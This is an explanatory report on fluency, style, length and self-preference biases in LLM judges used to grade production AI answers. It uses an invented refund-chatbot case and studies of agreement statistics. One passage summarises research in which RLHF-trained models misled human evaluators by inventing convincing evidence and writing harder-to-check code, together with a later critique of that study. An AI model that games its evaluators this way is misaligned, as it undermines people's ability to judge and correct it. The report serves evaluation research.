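# Reducing bias toward fluent answers in production AI evaluation

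## How automated grading works and why fluent answers can score too high

Companies that run AI products usually have far more answers to check than people to read them, so many have another large language model do the grading. This model, called an LLM judge, receives an AI system's output along with grading instructions and returns a verdict. Judges are fast and cheap. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, put the price of one verdict at about a tenth of a cent with a small model and one and a half cents with a larger one.

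Judges also make systematic mistakes, such as giving a wrong answer high marks because it reads well, or marking down a correct answer because it reads badly.

### What a judge receives and returns

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) prints a typical grading prompt in full. The prompt starts with a task description, which instructs the judge model to write feedback on the answer, stick to the criteria, and finish with a whole number from 1 to 5. The user's request and the answer under review come next, optionally followed by a reference answer that deserves full marks. The prompt ends with a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what earns each score. The judge returns a short paragraph of feedback and a number.

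The judge model can rely only on what it retained from training unless engineers connect it to a search tool or a database.

Pointwise scoring means grading one answer at a time, with a score or a pass/fail verdict. The instructions can be much less detailed than in the example above. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both a detailed rubric and a prompt that did little more than ask for a score from 1 to 10. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Most bias experiments use pairs because a choice between two answers can reveal a preference too slight to change a score on a five-point scale.

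Before launch, a team runs the system on a fixed set of test requests and has an LLM judge grade the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends such tests because they reveal problems before users encounter them. When engineers change a prompt or swap the underlying model, they run the old and new versions on the same requests and compare the grades. After launch, they can grade a sample of live traffic. In the survey behind LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 37.3% of all organisations and 44.8% of those with agents already in production evaluated live traffic. Those figures cover every kind of evaluation, and the organisations used LLM judges for breadth alongside human review.

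A judge's grade can also trigger an action. Gao and colleagues describe telecom support chatbots in which a judge could decide when to transfer the customer to a human agent. If the judge overrates a fluent but wrong answer, the customer isn't transferred.

### A refund answer that reads well and is wrong

Suppose an online shop gives refunds for 14 days after delivery. A customer writes that some headphones arrived on 3 March and asks whether they can still return them on 20 March. The shop's chatbot thanks the customer, says that the shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery, calculates a deadline of 2 April, and sets out the return procedure in four numbered steps. The grammar is perfect and the date arithmetic is right, but the chatbot used the wrong refund period, and the real deadline was 17 March.

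An earlier version of the chatbot answered the same question differently: "No. Refunds close 14 days after delivery, so yours closed on 17 March."

The shop's judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, helpfulness and clarity. Its prompt contains the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, but not the refund policy. The long answer gets a 5, with feedback that lists the clear deadline and easy steps as strengths. The short answer gets a 3, with feedback that describes it as abrupt. The shop would conclude from these results that the new version is an improvement.

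The judge may have made this mistake only because it did not have the refund policy. Thirty days is an ordinary refund period, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. A careful human grader from another company, given the same two texts and no policy, might well have made the same mistake. The scores alone therefore do not show that the answer's polish caused the error.

A simple way to find out is to keep the wrong deadline and remove the polish: "Yes. Refunds close 30 days after delivery, so you have until 2 April." If the judge also gives this version a 5, the polish added nothing and the missing policy explains the whole error. If the judge gives it a 3, the polish added two points. Both causes may also contribute. The result affects the choice of fix, because adding the policy to the prompt supplies the missing fact but does not by itself stop a judge from rewarding good prose.

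Something similar to the refund case has happened with real examiners. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes testing language models on the Polish exam for members of the National Board of Appeal. Human examiners gave the best system 37 points out of 100 on the written judgment. The longest text, at more than 3,500 words, cited provisions that do not exist, and the examiners remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model's grades differed substantially from theirs. As with the headphones, we cannot tell from this difference whether the automatic grader was swayed by good legal prose or did not know the law.

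Judges do much better when they can recognise the error. Gao and colleagues planted factual mistakes in answers to 50 general questions and asked six judges to score them. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 for the clean answers to 4.00 for the wrong ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 8.96 to 3.22. Padding the answers with extra words had little effect. It lowered GPT-4o's average from 9.12 to 8.78, whereas the usual complaint is that padding raises scores. These results are evidence that judges can mark down fluent answers that are wrong.

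It has limits, though. Gao and colleagues had picked the highest-scoring clean answers, which already stood near the top of a ten-point scale, so a judge that favors padding had almost no room to score the padded versions higher. It is also a little puzzling that GPT-4o gave the answers with planted errors an average of 4, since they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge still rated it 9 or more. And the model can check a general-knowledge mistake against its training, which it can't do for a shop's refund deadline.

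### What counts as fluency bias

Fluency bias is the tendency to grade an answer higher because it reads well, when its correctness and usefulness are no better.

A judge is biased toward fluency when it gives an answer a higher grade because the answer reads well. Good answers often read well too, so a judge that gives most of its high scores to well-written answers may be grading correctly. An unbiased judge gives the same grade to two answers that are equally correct and useful, even if one reads better.

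Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, write down the same idea for length in machine translation:

Bias at length l = (average score the judge gives to texts of length l) − (their true quality)

Here, true quality comes from human assessment. An unbiased judge's scores don't change with length when quality is fixed. The same formula describes fluency bias if fluency replaces length.

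The formula allows bias in either direction, and in translation the bias was against longer text. Zhang and colleagues took professional translations that they regarded as free of errors and tested them in lengths of one to five consecutive passages. As the text got longer, the score from a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points out of 100.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition of fluency. The researchers had altered a model's writing style and needed to check that its text was still readable. Their grading prompt defines fluent text as grammatical, coherent and natural to read. They told the judge to ignore factual accuracy and noted that a wrong sentence "can still be fluent if it reads smoothly". The 30-day refund answer is fluent by this definition.

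The same prompt also separates fluency from length, formatting, register and confident tone. Fluency doesn't depend on length, since a nine-word reply can be fully fluent and a long one can ramble. Well-formed headings and lists don't make a reply more fluent, and neither does a formal or polished register. "The deadline is 2 April" and "I believe the deadline is 2 April" read equally smoothly, but the second sounds less sure, and that hedge is useful information if the chatbot has good reason to be unsure.

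Few experiments isolate fluency this strictly. Most change formatting, length or tone while keeping the content equal, so they measure style bias, a preference for surface features in general. Style bias is the nearest available measurement of fluency bias, but the two can differ. A judge could score answers the same with or without bullet points and still mark down a correct answer for clumsy English.

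Two further biases appear in the same experiments and have different causes. Position bias occurs when the judge prefers an answer because of its place in the prompt, such as always favouring the first one. Giving the judge two identical answers will expose this bias, and it cannot arise between two answers when the judge grades one answer at a time.

Self-preference is a judge model's preference for its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines it as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer, compared with a similarly inferior answer from another model. The comparison is needed because a judge may favour its own wrong answer merely because the question is too hard for it. Self-preference is the drop in support when an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability replaces the judge's own.

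In practice, self-preference and style bias overlap. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a response's style influences how strongly a judge prefers its own work. A judge that gives higher scores to the kind of prose it writes will tend to give its own answers higher scores.

### Two hard cases

Giving a longer answer a higher grade is not bias if the answer is longer because it is more complete. For example, when a customer asks how to return a faulty item, a reply that covers packaging, the label and the drop-off point is more useful than one that stops after packaging.

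Soumik tested this situation with 25 pairs of answers. Each pair contained a full reply, averaging 485 words, and the same reply cut to about 40% of its length. Five judges chose the full version in 88% to 100% of cases. Those choices were correct, so treating every preference for length as a fault would wrongly penalize all five judges.

However, completeness depends on the request. The customer with the headphones wanted to know whether 20 March was too late to return them. The shop will refuse the return, so listing four numbered steps for it makes the answer longer without helping the customer.

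Formatting is a harder case because it sometimes makes an answer more useful. Eight steps for resetting a router are easier to follow as a numbered list than as a paragraph, because the reader can look away and find the place again, so a judge is right to reward the list. Putting bullet points around a one-sentence refund answer doesn't help the reader. Applying the definition to formatting therefore requires evidence about what readers gain from it, in addition to the text itself.

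Comparing a judge's scores with people's preferences is a good way to detect whether the judge favors qualities that readers don't. However, *Play Favorites* (2025) cites earlier work in which style bias and failure to notice misinformation were common among both human graders and language models. If people also overrate polished answers, a judge can match their preferences perfectly and still have fluency bias. Timing readers as they follow an answer's instructions, or counting their mistakes, would test usefulness more directly than asking which version they prefer.

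### Measuring the bias with pairs of equal content

The standard experiment builds pairs of answers that have the same content and differ in one surface feature. A fair judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik scores a judge's departure from that as

bias = P(judge prefers the styled version) − P(judge prefers the plain version)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and ties count towards neither term. A judge that never declares a tie and has a score of 0.76 picks the styled version 88% of the time.

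As part of a comparison of nine ways to reduce bias, Soumik built such pairs from 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. The pairs that tested style bias presented the same content once in markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type, and once in plain prose. The original set always put the markdown version first, which would have mixed style bias with position bias. A revision added every pair in the reverse order, and the style scores are averages over both orders.

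To test the effect of length, Soumik compared short answers averaging 64 words with expansions averaging 178 words, which were meant to elaborate without adding facts. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expansion was shorter than the original, so Soumik counted preferences by actual length.

| Judge | Style bias (markdown over prose) | Length preference (longer over shorter) | Chose the complete answer over a truncated one | Chose markdown in the 30 pairs that people also judged |
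|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% | 53% |
| Two human annotators | | | | 57% |

Four of the five judges strongly prefer markdown. Three judges prefer longer text, GPT-4o is close to neutral on length, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly prefers shorter text. One passage of Soumik's paper says that every model prefers concise answers, but the paper's own tables contradict this. A team that tested Claude Sonnet 4 only for a bias toward long answers would have found nothing wrong and missed its style bias of 0.68.

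*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found the same variation in a different set of judges, in which three models showed length bias and one did not. The paper warns that a single figure for accuracy against human preferences can hide such biases. A team therefore has to measure bias in the judge it uses.

The judges may prefer markdown partly because it improves some answers, and the results by topic give this explanation some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored +1.00 on mathematics, meaning that they chose markdown every time, but only +0.25 and 0.00 respectively on creative writing. A blanket preference for markdown would not weaken so much between topics. Soumik grants that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in technical answers.

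To test this, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs and picked the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the readers' rate. The bias formula gives the readers a score of 0.14 and GPT-4o a score of 0.13, so a small positive score does not necessarily mean that a judge's preferences differ from people's.

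This is thin evidence for a large claim, because only two people annotated the 30 pairs, one of them was the study's author, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, hardly better than a coin toss. Soumik puts the margin of error on the annotators' 57% at about 13 points either way. The Gemini models' rates of 90% and 97% are well above that range, but Llama's 73% is only just above it. The comparison supports the claim that some judges favor markdown more than these two annotators did. It doesn't show how much of that preference is justified in, say, a set of coding answers, or what a particular shop's customers would prefer.

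The pairs also compare only markdown with prose, and do not vary grammar, flow or confidence. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025 on models that now have successors, so the results are better evidence of how large the bias can get than of how large it is in any judge used today.

### Why another audit found almost no length bias

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about length. They found that every judge scored below 0.011 for length bias, and they suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models.

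The disagreement with Soumik must come from what the two studies measured rather than from better models, because all five of Soumik's judges are among the other study's 21. Llama 3.3 70B has a length preference of +0.44 in one study and a length bias of 0.0011 in the other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures are +0.40 and 0.0025.

Soumik used artificial pairs with roughly equal content and counted how often each judge chose the longer text. Norman and colleagues used 2,391 natural pairs from MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot answers with human verdicts. For each judge, they computed the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. Correlations run from −1 to 1 and are on a different scale from Soumik's counts. A correlation of 0.01 means length accounts for about a hundredth of one per cent of the variation in verdicts.

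In natural pairs, one answer may be right and the other wrong, or one may ignore half the request. Such differences can decide the verdict, so a judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers might still show a tiny correlation on a set where few pairs are equally good. The correlation also does not hold quality fixed. A fair judge will show a positive correlation if longer answers in the set tend to be better, and a judge biased toward length may show none if they tend to be worse. This does not make the result of Norman and colleagues wrong, but their number measures how closely length and verdict are correlated on that set, whereas fluency bias is defined as the effect of length when everything else is equal.

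If the shop wants to know whether length has been driving its existing comparisons, something like the correlation on its own data is informative. If engineers are about to adopt a new prompt that makes every answer wordier without changing its content, the controlled result is the relevant one, because the old and new answers will differ in the same way as Soumik's artificial pairs.

Norman and colleagues say that their finding should not be read as proof that length bias is solved. They used a single comparison prompt and switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it. They also measured only length, and did not test the preference for markdown, which is the larger of the two effects in Soumik's data for every judge except Llama.

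### Is fluency just text that the judge finds probable?

A language model assigns a probability to each successive token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity summarises these probabilities, and lower perplexity means the model gave the text a higher probability. *Play Favorites* cites work showing that judges tend to give higher scores to text with lower perplexity, a tendency that researchers call familiarity bias. Judges may reward fluent prose simply because they assign it a high probability, in which case anyone could use that probability to measure fluency.

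*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the theory on judges that favour answers in English. The researchers gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, sometimes in different languages, and told them to ignore the language. If familiarity alone explained the favouritism, perplexity should account for it.

Perplexity explained some of the judge's preference. In Zhou and colleagues' detailed analysis of one multilingual judge, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the strength of the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Adding language to the statistical model improved its predictions, most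 of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity figures contain noise, which would make perplexity look less important than it is. The answers they tested were also short multiple-choice options, which are very different from a support conversation.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI judges favour answers from related models. Judges from four model families compared answers from all four, but none saw its own output. On average, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family. Judges also assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, leaving a smaller but still significant effect. Awuni and colleagues call the 61% figure descriptive because it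 does not establish that the probability caused the preference.

Familiarity therefore explains only part of the effect in both studies. It is also conceptually distinct from fluency. Repetitive text can be highly predictable yet unpleasant to read, and Anand and colleagues' prompt counts such repetition as a defect. Dense technical prose can be fluent even if a model predicts it poorly throughout.

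Perplexity depends on content as well as wording. Thirty days is a common refund period, so a judge might assign a higher probability to the shop's wrong deadline than to the right one, even if the two sentences were otherwise identical. The wrong sentence would then score high because its deadline is familiar, and adjusting for style would not correct the score.

Many product teams could not run the calculation anyway, because most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' audit do not release the token probabilities it needs. A team can instead rewrite fifty of its own answers in a plainer style, check that the content has not changed, and grade both versions. This requires only the judge.

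## What agreement with human judgement measures

Rewriting fifty answers in a plainer style shows whether polish affects a judge's verdicts, but not how often those verdicts are right. To find that out, teams have people grade some of the same answers and count how often the judge agrees with them. According to Norman and colleagues, most validation of judges still relies on this raw percentage. You can't tell from the percentage which mistakes the judge makes. Using it to measure accuracy also assumes that the people's verdicts are correct, although good prose can mislead people too.

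### One audit, four measures

Suppose that the online shop asks a support specialist to mark 400 of the chatbot's answers as pass or fail, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The invented results are:

| | Specialist passes | Specialist fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 284 | 52 | 336 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 52 | 64 |
| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that get the same verdict from both graders. Here it is (284 + 52) / 400, or 84%.

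Some of that agreement would occur by luck. The judge passes 84% of the answers and the specialist passes 74%. If both handed out verdicts at those rates without reading anything, they would both pass 62.2% of the answers (0.84 × 0.74) and both fail 4.2% (0.16 × 0.26), so they would agree on about 66.3%. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

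For the shop, kappa is (0.84 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, so the judge is about halfway between the two.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's accuracy separately on good and bad answers, taking the specialist's verdicts as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 284 of 296, or 96%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 52 of 104, or 50%, which is hard to infer from the overall agreement of 84%.

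Agreement and kappa also change with the mix of good and bad answers, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the chatbot improves until only 30 of 400 answers are bad, and the judge still passes 96% of the good ones and half of the bad ones. Agreement rises to 92.5% and kappa falls to 0.46. The judge now passes 370 answers, as many as the specialist, because the 15 bad answers it passes cancel out the 15 good ones it rejects. A later section explains how to correct a judge's pass rate for such errors.

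Specificity is the most useful of the four numbers for a team that wants to catch bad answers, but it is the hardest to measure. The margin of error on the 50% specificity is about 10 percentage points either way with 104 bad answers, and would be about 18 with only 30.

### Judges that pass almost everything

Some real judges are more lopsided than the shop's. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Feedback was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that the student hadn't written. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the labels for five of those took about 200 hours.

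Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but also passed the smallest share of valid feedback, at 83.8%.

Raw agreement is a very poor guide here because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passes 96% of good items and fails 25% of bad ones would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, while a rule that passed everything would agree 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching errors, but its rates work out to about 82% agreement, so a team choosing by raw agreement would rank it below the rule that passes everything.

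Kappa barely distinguishes the two judges, at about 0.24 for the lenient judge and 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, the lenient judge would catch about 19 of the 75 bad ones and wrongly reject 37 good ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 40 and wrongly reject 150. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, which no agreement statistic measures.

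Missing information is a less likely explanation here than it was for the refund answer, because the task included the student's program, the assignment and its tests. But the result isn't direct evidence of fluency bias either. Jain and colleagues didn't vary how the feedback was written, and a judge that can't follow the code might pass bad feedback however it was written. They also tested only one task and leave open whether the pattern holds for others.

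Which kind of error a judge makes more often depends on the model and the prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026) compares judges with human labels on whether answers respect human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while another judge raised more false alarms than it missed violations. With instructions alone, Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm. Adding worked examples to its prompt cut the ratio to about five to one. A team therefore has to count both kinds of error for its own judge.

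### Agreeing about preferences and agreeing about correctness

The result also depends on who the humans are. A careful customer who doesn't know the refund policy may like the answer that promises 30 days, but the support specialist knows it is wrong. Agreement with customers therefore measures how well a judge predicts what they like, while agreement with specialists measures how well it identifies correct answers.

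Norman and colleagues' audit covers both kinds of label. It contains about 541,000 judgements by 21 judges on three public test sets. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers people preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected.

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. An MT-Bench verdict can be the first answer, the second answer or a tie. If all three are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78.

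Ties probably explain much of the rest of the gap. The percentages leave out every pair that people called a tie. If the kappas include those pairs, they also count the judge's failures to recognise a tie. On RewardBench, where every pair has a chosen answer and so none are ties, chance accounts for nearly the whole gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement there should give a kappa of about 0.91, and the measured value is 0.90.

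The best judge on one test set may be mediocre on another. In the paper's full results, Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, though the abstract reports a largest shift of 14. Some of this movement means little because the MT-Bench kappas are so close that a tiny difference can move a judge several places. The JudgeBench kappas separate the judges far more clearly, ranging from 0.27 to 0.88.

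The next table sets both kinds of agreement beside the style bias that Soumik measured in five of these judges:

| Judge | Kappa with preferences (MT-Bench) | Kappa with correctness (JudgeBench) | Style bias (markdown over prose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.44 | 0.63 | +0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
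| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | +0.40 |

The five judges score almost the same on preferences, but the three that favor markdown most do about twice as well on correctness as the other two. Five judges are too few to show that markdown bias and accuracy are correlated, and the studies used different questions and prompts. But GPT-4o has little style bias and is still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a team that measures only one of these traits learns little about the other.

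Repeatability is an even weaker test. Norman and colleagues ran judges several times on the same items and measured how consistently each repeated its verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias. It favored one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair judge. Reversing the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a repeatability of 0.988 and one position winning about 62% of the time.

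Both can be true because a judge that always picked the first answer, or always picked the more polished one, would be perfectly repeatable.

### Questions with more than one reasonable grade

The chatbot's short reply correctly refused a refund for the headphones, but competent graders could disagree about whether it was helpful. One might pass it because it answers the question, while another might fail it because it doesn't mention the manufacturer's warranty. A third might find both verdicts defensible and pick one because the form requires a verdict.

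Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study the third grader's situation. Rating indeterminacy means that a grader can regard more than one rating of an item as correct, because the instructions leave room for interpretation. If the form allows only one choice, two graders with the same opinion can choose different ratings. The specialist and the judge might both think that either a pass or a fail would be correct for the short reply, but the specialist tends to pass such cases and the judge tends to fail them. The audit would count the judge's rating as an error.

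The remedy is to compare all the ratings that each grader considers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. They picked one judge by the usual forced-choice agreement and another by comparing the full sets of reasonable ratings, then checked how well each did in practical uses such as filtering content. The usual method chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the other. In their toxicity example, the usual method ranked the best of eight judges second from last.

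The 31% is an estimate of how bad the problem can get. The existing datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted the other option, and they repeated the comparison for a range of assumptions. They did measure how models settle such cases, and the models differed widely. People plausibly differ from the models too.

The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both pass and fail are reasonable. The shop could also make its criteria more specific, for example by stating that a correct refusal counts as helpful even if it lists no alternatives. Ambiguous cases can also hide fluency bias, because when both verdicts are defensible, a judge can favour the better-written answer every time without any single verdict being clearly wrong.

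### People reward confident and persuasive answers too

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many factual errors people notice. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some texts were written under hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, some under hidden instructions to sound cautious and unsure, and a baseline set with no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text and were advised to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves.

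| Tone of the text | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which contained the most. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones.

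The 300 texts covered five sets of instructions, two of which varied the complexity of the language, so each rate in the right-hand column is based on no more than about 15 errors. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they accept that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious texts differed in more than tone, as they were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment is therefore less controlled than Soumik's, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

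Factual errors affected overall quality scores even less. In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked errors while another rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for how happy they would be with each one as a user. Refusals to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, the correlation between how assertive a text sounded and its quality rating was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, since good answers may also sound more assertive.

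*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares models on two tasks before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that earn high scores from people or from an automatic stand-in for them. In the first task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a story. They could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it.

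Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the models were right. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers. On stories, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

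The story answers had become more persuasive in ways that resemble fluency, arguing more consistently and inventing more convincing evidence. The programs misled evaluators for a different reason. They had become harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the training half of this study. They examined the code and found that the automatic scorer for the story task was never given the story. The model being trained was given an extract too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score mainly by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller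 changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, and the model no longer raised its score at the expense of accuracy.

They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their criticism mainly undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It has less bearing on the finding that matters for an audit, that evaluators with three minutes per answer accepted many wrong answers, and accepted more of them when the arguments were better.

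### How copying people's bias raises agreement

If people overlook errors in polished answers, a judge can agree with them more often by overlooking the same errors. Suppose the shop collects 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong but well written. Its reviewers, in a hurry, pass all the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones.

One judge has the refund policy and fails all 20 wrong answers. It agrees with the reviewers 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. A second judge is swayed by the same prose as the reviewers and passes the 12 wrong answers they passed, so its agreement is 100% and its kappa is 1. Sensitivity doesn't reveal the problem either, because the first judge's sensitivity measured against the reviewers is only 87%, which makes it look too strict.

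Soumik defines bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". That definition suits a team that wants to predict what readers will choose, but it misses any bias that judges share with readers. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that removing a feature that both people and judges value could widen the gap between them. The paper therefore recommends correcting judges relative to human preferences if the goal is to match people. That may be the right goal for a shop choosing between two product descriptions. It is the wrong goal for answers about refund deadlines, where a correction that lowers agreement with hurried reviewers may be an improvement.

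The risk grows when a team tunes its judge to agree with people. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly revises a judge's prompt and treats agreement with human labels as a central measure of quality. If the labels contain fluency bias, this tuning will tend to select prompts that reproduce it. Labels from specialists who have the policy open and enough time to check it would reduce this risk, because agreement with them would depend on the facts.

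### Agreement between people as a yardstick

Even careful experts don't always agree, so 100% agreement with people is often the wrong target for a judge. *PromptOps* recommends comparing how often a judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's set of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared AI-made documents, spreadsheets and other files with a human expert's work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. The grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% agreement among the professionals themselves.

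The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. Each verdict counts as 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. The automated grader gets at most three quarters of the way from 50% to the experts' level. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

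The experts' 70.8% also doesn't measure correctness. They often considered style, format and appearance, which can be part of a slide deck's quality. A grader could reach 70.8% by sharing their taste in layout while missing errors in the figures.

The rate of agreement between human raters, against which a grader is compared, varies greatly with the task. *MKA* (2026) applied GDPval's measure to pass/fail criteria for professional tasks, where human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time and the automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. The grader's agreement rate was 96.4% of the human rate, but it disagreed with the raters on 3.8% of verdicts, 19 times the 0.2% on which they disagreed with each other.

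A comparison can also make the judge look better than people of equal accuracy if it measures the judge against a group's consensus but the people against each other. Suppose three people and a judge each give the right verdict 80% of the time on pass/fail questions, with independent errors. Any two of the people will agree with each other 68% of the time. The judge will agree with the majority of the three about 74% of the time, because the majority is right more often than any one person.

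In the 2026 study *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, the judge agreed with the aggregate human label 89.9% of the time overall, while individual people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. On genre, style and tone, the judge's figure was slightly higher than the people's, and the paper notes that the use of aggregate labels may be the reason. A fair comparison would hold out one person at a time and score both that person and the judge against the others' labels.

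Average agreement can also hide differences between the systems being compared. GDPval's grader agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to self-preference. When the shop compares an old chatbot with a new one, it should measure its judge's agreement with people separately for each version. If the judge penalises the new version's mistakes less, the new version can win without being better.

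## Comparing two answers side by side

The shop wants to know whether its new chatbot is better than the old one. It could score every answer from 1 to 5 and compare the averages, but pairwise comparison is more direct: a judge sees both chatbots' answers to the same question and picks the better one. This can reveal small differences that scores miss. It also picks up differences in polish, and some judges give polish more weight when comparing answers than when scoring them separately.

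### The procedure

The prompt contains the request, the two answers labelled A and B, and instructions on what to compare. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt for judging whether answers obey formatting instructions. The judge must check each answer against every instruction, then reply A, B, or C for a tie. It must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

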